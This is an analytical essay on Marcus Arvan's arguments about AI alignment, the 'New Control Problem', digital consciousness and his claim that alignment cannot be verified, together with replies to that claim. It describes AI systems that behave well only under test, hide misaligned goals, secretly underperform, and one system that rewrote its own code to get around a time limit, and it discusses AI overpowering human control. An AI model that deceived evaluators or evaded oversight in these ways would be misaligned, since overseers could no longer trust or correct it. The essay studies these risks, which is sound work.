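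Russell suggests that the AI should ignore preferences for other people's suffering. Arvan argues that this brings back the trilemma. If "suffering" strictly means signs of severe distress, the AI might try to stop the Allies from landing in Normandy, free violent criminals and prevent parents from sending a child to their room. If it aims to minimise total suffering, it may reason as VIKI did. It might even decide that people would prefer a pleasant virtual world. Arvan cites a study that asked students to imagine that their lives were virtual and that they were really in a maximum-security prison. Only 13% wanted to return to reality. Since the alternative was prison, the result is weak evidence that people would give up ordinary life for a simulation.

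Russell or his supporters could reply that Arvan overlooks the AI's uncertainty about what people want. He includes it in his summary of the proposal but leaves it out when he imagines the AI enslaving people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a drastic plan is worth 10 if people want it and −100 if they do not, and that the AI is 95% sure they do. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If the AI asks first and acts only with people's consent, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, minus any loss from asking. So an AI that wants to satisfy people's preferences has a reason to ask them, and to treat their horror as evidence against the plan.

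This reply has merit, but it fails if the AI becomes nearly certain, believes that people misjudge what they will want later, or can manipulate their answers. It also assumes that the AI has the goal its developers intended. Arvan warns that an AI might behave well in tests only in order to get out of them, as a child who obeys at home may behave differently at college. Examining its internal workings might not help, since a superintelligent AI could rewrite its own code to mislead researchers. He later developed this worry into an argument that nobody can reliably verify alignment.

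Arvan's other Inhuman example is the "coherent extrapolated volition" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Under this proposal, AI would act on the values people would share after reflecting rationally for a long time. Arvan objects that there may be no such values, because philosophers who reflect for a lifetime still disagree. He adds that if the AI did find an answer, it might settle on utilitarianism and enslave people for the greater good.

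Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the problem of disagreement. His 2004 definition, which Moore and Gottlieb quote in *Alignment*, applies "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". If people still disagreed after reflection, the AI would have no shared wish to act on. Having it act only on shared wishes is safer than imposing one side's theory, but could leave it with very little guidance.

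Arvan argues that even Better-Human agents, which seem to offer a solution, are risky because removing some human faults can magnify others. His example is Thanos, the villain of *Avengers: Infinity War*, who kills half of all living things to give the rest a sustainable future. Thanos dismisses objections as selfishness, and Arvan thinks he has too much conscience. People disagree about how impartial a good person should be, so a machine that some regard as a saint may look to others like a dangerous fanatic. This also counts against Arvan's own 2018 prediction that AI would be morally better than people.

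### The New Control Problem

Human-Like agents might learn morality as children do, through experiment and feedback. Arvan sees grounds for "cautious optimism" about this and mentions his 2018 proposal as one way to build such agents. But he now describes theories of human moral psychology, including his own, as highly speculative. An accurate copy of that psychology would also include selfishness and weakness of will, and the machines might be far more capable than people.

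Human-Like agents would plausibly be persons too, with interests of their own and conscious experiences of pleasure and pain. Arvan draws on the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza to argue that they would deserve moral consideration similar to what human beings deserve. His New Control Problem is how to make sure that humans and Human-Like agents have a just amount of control over each other, whereas the usual control problem is how people can keep control of AI.

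If developers left the machines free, they might use their greater abilities to take over governments or exterminate people. If developers added kill switches, people would be tempted to abuse their power over the machines. Developers could prevent the machines from even objecting, but Arvan says this would make the machines "thought-slaves".

Arvan thinks any solution needs what David Hume and Rawls called "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which people can realistically expect to treat one another justly. For Rawls, these include broadly similar needs and interests, and powers similar enough that nobody can dominate everyone else. Arvan points out that human dictators tend to fall in the long run because none of them is vastly more capable than other people. An advanced AI could be that much more capable, and it could also move around the world through the internet.

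Arvan considers four remedies and has doubts about each. Implants that made people and machines treat each other fairly might introduce new moral errors, and many people would refuse them. Limiting the machines' intelligence could be unjust to them. Raising human abilities to match could start an arms race, and mass surveillance of the machines also raises questions of justice. He concludes that nobody yet knows how to solve the problems with any of the three kinds of agent, which "may or may not be surmountable".

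His moral theory helps explain this scepticism. If prudent people are fair partly because others can retaliate, a machine that people could not punish would have much less reason to be fair, even if it could imagine the future well.

But Arvan treats Human-Like agents largely as a single group facing humanity. If they resembled people, they would also compete with one another, and some might side with humans. Machines of roughly equal power could restrain any machine that tried to dominate, though they might still agree to neglect human interests.

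### Consciousness in digital machines

Part of the New Control Problem depends on Human-Like agents being conscious. In June 2022, however, Arvan and Maley argued in the journal *Synthese* that if panpsychism is true, digital AI may be incapable of coherent conscious experience. Panpsychism is the view that consciousness, or some simple form of it, is a basic feature of the physical world, like mass or charge. Arvan and Maley focus on the most common version, which holds that very small physical things have simple conscious properties that combine to make up human consciousness.

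Their argument relies on the difference between analog and digital representation. An analog device represents one quantity by another that rises and falls with it. In a liquid thermometer, the column gets taller as the temperature rises. A digital device uses strings of digits, and the string "73" is no taller than "72". A typical digital computer represents 436 as 110110100, with one voltage for each 1 and another for each 0.

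Arvan and Maley present evidence that brains are at least partly analog. As a sound gets louder, neurons in the inner ear fire faster and the experience of loudness grows. If panpsychism is true, they argue, the brain must combine tiny physical quantities, and the simple experiences that come with them, in a way that preserves this match. Digital computers do not preserve it. If five volts carried an experience of red and zero volts an experience of green, a computer would experience only a jumble of red and green, like static on an old television, whether it was processing a picture of a banana or the sound of a jet engine.

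More voltage levels would not solve the problem. A computer that used ten levels would represent 828 with eight volts for both the hundreds and the ones, although those digits stand for 800 and 8. Arvan and Maley call such an AI "phenomenally scrambled", though it might still behave just like a person and cry out in pain.

The conclusion depends on panpsychism. Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, can accept that an accurate digital simulation of a brain would be conscious. Even for panpsychists, the argument has a gap. Firing rates are properties of whole neurons, while panpsychists of this kind assign the simplest experiences to much smaller things, and Arvan and Maley admit that nobody knows how the two levels are related. This makes it hard to be sure that brains preserve the match and computers do not. A later preprint, *Non-analogical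 panpsychism*, disputes their use of the analog distinction and argues that AI may be conscious even if panpsychism is true.

The argument is compatible with the claim that Human-Like agents would plausibly be conscious, because Arvan and Maley do not assert panpsychism and leave open whether analog machines could have coherent experience. But in the paper on the New Control Problem, Arvan expects advanced AI to use deep learning, which today runs almost entirely on digital hardware. If panpsychism is true and the argument is correct, AI on digital hardware would have no coherent pleasure or pain. Its claim to rights would have to rest on its intelligence and interests, which would weaken the case against controlling it. It would be just as dangerous, because scrambled experience need not change how it behaves.

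A similar difficulty affects the 2018 proposal, in which mental time-travel means imagining what it would be like to experience possible futures. A digital AI with scrambled experience could not do that, although a simulation of the process might produce the behaviour Arvan wants.

McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that agnosticism is the only justifiable position on whether an AI is conscious, because both biological and functional theories claim more than the evidence supports. If he is right, developers of Human-Like agents would have to decide how tightly to control them without knowing whether the controls wronged anyone.

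## The claim that alignment cannot be verified, 2024 to 2026

In his 2022 paper on the New Control Problem, Arvan warned that an AI might behave well in tests only to get out of them. He later argued that no amount of testing could rule this out. *AI & Society* published the argument online in 2024 and in print in 2025 as *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands: A Proof That Controlling Misaligned Large Language Models Is the Best Anyone Can Hope For*. His 2018 trilemma concerned what programmers should tell a machine to do. In the new paper he asks whether they could ever find out what it had learned, so his argument would apply even if they had chosen the right goal.

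### The argument

Arvan writes about the "functions" that a model learns, meaning the rules that take it from inputs to outputs. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Large language models are so complex that researchers have to work out what functions they have learned largely by observing their outputs and the activity of their networks.
2. At any given time, researchers have observed a model in only some of the conditions it could meet.
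3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well. Each matches the aligned one up to some later time or event and then departs from it.
4. Observations that fit several functions equally well give no reliable grounds for choosing among them.
5. Researchers can therefore never reliably establish that a model, or any part of one, has learned an aligned function.

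Arvan then concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect. This does not follow from the fifth statement, because not knowing whether a coin is fair is different from knowing that it is probably biased.

He supports the argument with four ideas from philosophy. One is underdetermination, the problem that the same evidence can fit incompatible hypotheses. For instance, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, and they can go anywhere beyond the last point.

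Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" turns this into a puzzle about prediction. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are grue" predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue, and it is hard to say why past evidence favours one prediction over the other.

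Saul Kripke found a related puzzle about rules in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 might have meant "quus" by "plus", where "quus" is a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Nothing in their past answers or thoughts seems to settle which rule they were following.

The last idea is the theory-ladenness of observation: what people observe depends partly on the concepts they bring. A researcher who labels a pattern of activity in a network "honesty" has already interpreted it, perhaps wrongly. Arvan needs this idea because researchers might otherwise hope to verify alignment by looking inside the model.

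Tanswell and Berg (2025) also apply Kripke's puzzle to language models. They argue that neither computer verification nor human checking can properly justify a model's mathematical proofs. That seems too strong, because a computer check of every step gives people good reason to accept a theorem, whatever rule the model followed in writing the proof. Alignment is harder to verify because it concerns everything a model might do later, and nobody can check all of that in advance.

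### The article in Scientific American

Arvan (2025) made the argument to general readers in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article published in a popular science magazine on 27 January 2025. The article begins with chatbots that threatened their users and "Scientist", a Sakana AI system that rewrote its own code to get around a time limit. Arvan asks why developers have not solved such problems despite enormous spending, and answers that they are attempting the impossible.

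Arvan's main example compares the function "tell humans the truth" with a second function, which is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. A model with either function would give the same answers in every test before that date, so he concludes that no research could tell them apart until it was too late. The date has passed without any model gaining such power, so nobody has tested the second function, and a sceptic can replace the date with a later one.

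Arvan uses chess to show the scale of the problem. By his figures, chess has 10⁴⁰ legal moves and between 10¹¹¹ and 10¹²³ possible moves in total. He puts ChatGPT at about 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. He says that users could give it an "uncountably large" number of prompts, and that the number of functions it can learn is therefore infinite in practice.

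The word "uncountably" is wrong here. In mathematics, a set is uncountable if no list, even an infinite one, could include all its members. But language models use a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so one could in principle list every possible prompt, starting with the prompts of one token, then two, and so on. If prompts have a maximum length, the list is finite, though very long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens.

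A model of fixed size can't learn infinitely many functions either. If each of Arvan's 1.75 trillion parameters is 16 bits, there are at most 2 to the power of 28 trillion ways to set them. These corrections barely affect his practical point, since nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. They matter more to his claim to have a proof, which requires that there always be infinitely many misaligned functions a model could have learned.

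Arvan concludes that people can get "adequately aligned" behaviour from AI only in the way they get it from one another, through police, military and social practices. These practices would reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave. He warns that safety tests can create an illusion of progress, and that researchers, legislators and the public may want to believe the illusion.

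The technology forum Slashdot picked up the article the next day, and PJ Media's *Do We Need AI 'Police' to Tame Large Language Model Behavior?* (2025) retold it for a conservative audience on 31 January. Live Science republished it on 11 February and claimed in the headline that a misaligned AI would hide its misalignment "just long enough to cause harm". Within hours, a member called Judi Lynn posted it on Democratic Underground, a left-of-centre forum.

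Academic writers on the same problems have paid Arvan's argument less attention. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) surveys what behaviour and internal evidence can show about these systems and does not cite him. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann 2026) reaches a similar conclusion to Arvan's through computer science and does not cite him either. The main objections to his argument are therefore general ones, not replies to him.

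### Friends, emeralds and probabilities

If Arvan's reasoning works for language models, it seems to work for everything else. A friend who has always been honest might be following the rule "be honest until 2030". All the evidence for the law of gravity also fits a law that stops holding next Tuesday. Most people think they have good reason to reject these possibilities. If they are right, evidence can favour one hypothesis over another that fits it equally well, and the fourth premise is false.

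Arvan could reply that people know a great deal about one another because they share the same kind of body and upbringing, while a language model is a new kind of thing. That difference is real, but the reply depends on using background knowledge to choose between rules that fit the same behaviour. Researchers have background knowledge about models too, because they know how training works.

Such knowledge matters because, in probability theory, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well does not change their relative probability, which still depends on how plausible they were beforehand. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a researcher in 2026 is 90% confident that a model will always tell the truth. The researcher gives a 5% chance to its lying from the start of 2027, 2.5% to its lying from the start of 2028, and so on, halving each time. There are infinitely many of these rival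 hypotheses, but their probabilities add up to only 10%. If the model is still truthful once 2027 begins, the first rival is ruled out, and the probability that the model will always tell the truth rises to 0.90/0.95, or about 95%.

The number of misaligned functions therefore does not show how likely misalignment is. Arvan had made a similar mistake about infinitely many possible future selves in his first book. In the article he also accepts that infinitely many *aligned* goals fit the same test results, so counting goals cannot show whether alignment or misalignment is more likely.

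Some researchers think training favors simple functions. A rule with an exception for one particular midnight looks more complicated than the same rule without it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes what models learn, suggests that larger models may even be easier to understand, because their extra capacity may let them learn simpler structures that different models share. If training does favor simple functions, most of the strange functions in Arvan's argument are very unlikely.

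However, a simple rule can still be unsafe. A model that followed the rule "say whatever evaluators will approve of" could look honest for as long as evaluators were able to check. Großmann describes the related problem of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Arvan has a better argument, which is that models learn to reason strategically and that the best strategy for a model with misaligned goals is to hide them. Unlike the bare count, this gives a reason to take one particular kind of misaligned function seriously. But it is a claim about what training tends to produce, so it needs evidence. Arvan points to models that recognise tests and conceal their abilities, but if observations can never reliably show what a model has learned, they can't reliably show that it has learned to deceive.

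### Looking inside the model

In Goodman's emerald example and Kripke's addition example, an observer has only outward evidence, or at most a person's own thoughts, while researchers who study a language model have far more. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that these researchers know all the model's parameters, can compute its output for any input, and can intervene at any point in the calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation's steps to match the model's internal steps, in addition to predicting the right outputs.

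Researchers test such explanations by changing the model. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information.

Arvan anticipates part of this objection, since his first premise covers network activity as well as outputs. In the article he denies that Anthropic "mapped the mind" of a model by isolating millions of concepts inside it. He is right that a component which seems to represent honesty in a thousand examples may do something else in the next. But a model with fixed parameters computes only one function from inputs to outputs. An always-truthful model and a model that will lie later must differ somewhere in their parameters, so the full evidence, which researchers have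 but cannot yet interpret, does not fit both.

The time limit in Arvan's example is also easier to test than he suggests. A language model with fixed parameters has no clock, so it can react to the date only if its input contains the date or a clue to it. Researchers can therefore tell it that the year is 2030 and observe how it behaves. A capable model might recognise the deception, and power over humanity is much harder to fake convincingly than a date. But this difficulty comes from the model's ability to detect tests, which researchers can study, rather than from the logic of grue.

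Kripke's puzzle is less relevant than the other three ideas because it concerns what makes one answer correct, given the rule a person meant to follow. Safety researchers need to know what a model will do, and they can leave open whether it "means" truth or some strange substitute.

Interpreting a model's internal workings is still difficult. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that models sometimes use different procedures for slight variations of the same task, and contain many separate clusters of components that do the same thing. When researchers switch off one part, others may change to compensate. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, is more cautious.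 It accepts that behaviour can seldom show conclusively that a model is aligned, and says interpretability is very far from providing the confidence needed for a final check before release.

Results in computer science support Arvan's conclusion more firmly than the philosophical puzzles do. Großmann reports a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal about checking an alignment property across every possible input. For a basic type of neural network, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. For systems that can run any computer program, it is undecidable, so no method can always give the right answer. Agarwal also shows that when the range of inputs is open-ended, such a property generally cannot be certified from a finite number of observations.

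These results concern the worst case. As Großmann notes, they do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to check, and developers may be able to build models that are easier to verify than an arbitrary one. Arvan's argument, however, would apply equally to a model built for inspection.

### Catching hidden misbehaviour

One recent case suggests that Arvan is right to distrust ordinary tests but wrong to think that research cannot improve on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then found a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The true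 rate could be higher, since the method only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

Arvan says people can never know that a model has misaligned goals until after it misbehaves. In this case, the model misbehaved in tests before Anthropic released it, which left time to investigate.

Researchers could also look for secret underperformance without examining a model's internal activity. They could give a model the same coding tasks under two descriptions, once as safety research and once as research to make AI more capable. A model that secretly held back on safety research would complete fewer of the tasks when they were described that way. But the comparison would miss a model that held back equally under both descriptions, which is a point in Arvan's favour.

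### Control without proof

Engineers rarely have proof that a machine is safe, so they often rely on evidence that failures are rare. If a model passes three million independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in a million similar cases. Such testing is useful for ordinary errors, but it provides much less evidence about a model that misbehaves only in circumstances the tests left out, such as when it holds real power over critical infrastructure, which is Arvan's example of something nobody has safely tested.

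Scale is a further difficulty, because a model that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million will fail a thousand times a day. Großmann makes this point against people who think approximate alignment is good enough, and adds that failures may spread as AI systems copy themselves or interact. He still considers alignment important for reducing risk, and wants developers and institutions to keep monitoring the effects of AI after release. This position is more moderate than calling alignment a fool's errand, and it fits the evidence better.

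Arvan's remedy of policing and deterrence still requires prediction, because penalties work only if a model continues to respond to them. If past behaviour cannot show that a model will tell the truth next year, it cannot show that the model will respond to penalties then either. A model could follow the rule "obey the police until they can no longer stop me". Locks and limits on access would depend less on a model's motives, but people would still have to rely on past evidence that these measures work.

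The comparison with human society is also weak because an advanced AI might be able to overpower everyone else, as Arvan had warned in 2022. *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025) argues that disapproval and exclusion keep people in line partly because no individual can do this. Police and armies may be enough to restrain AI systems that are weaker than the societies they operate in, but Arvan worries most about more powerful systems, for which he had already found no satisfactory form of control.
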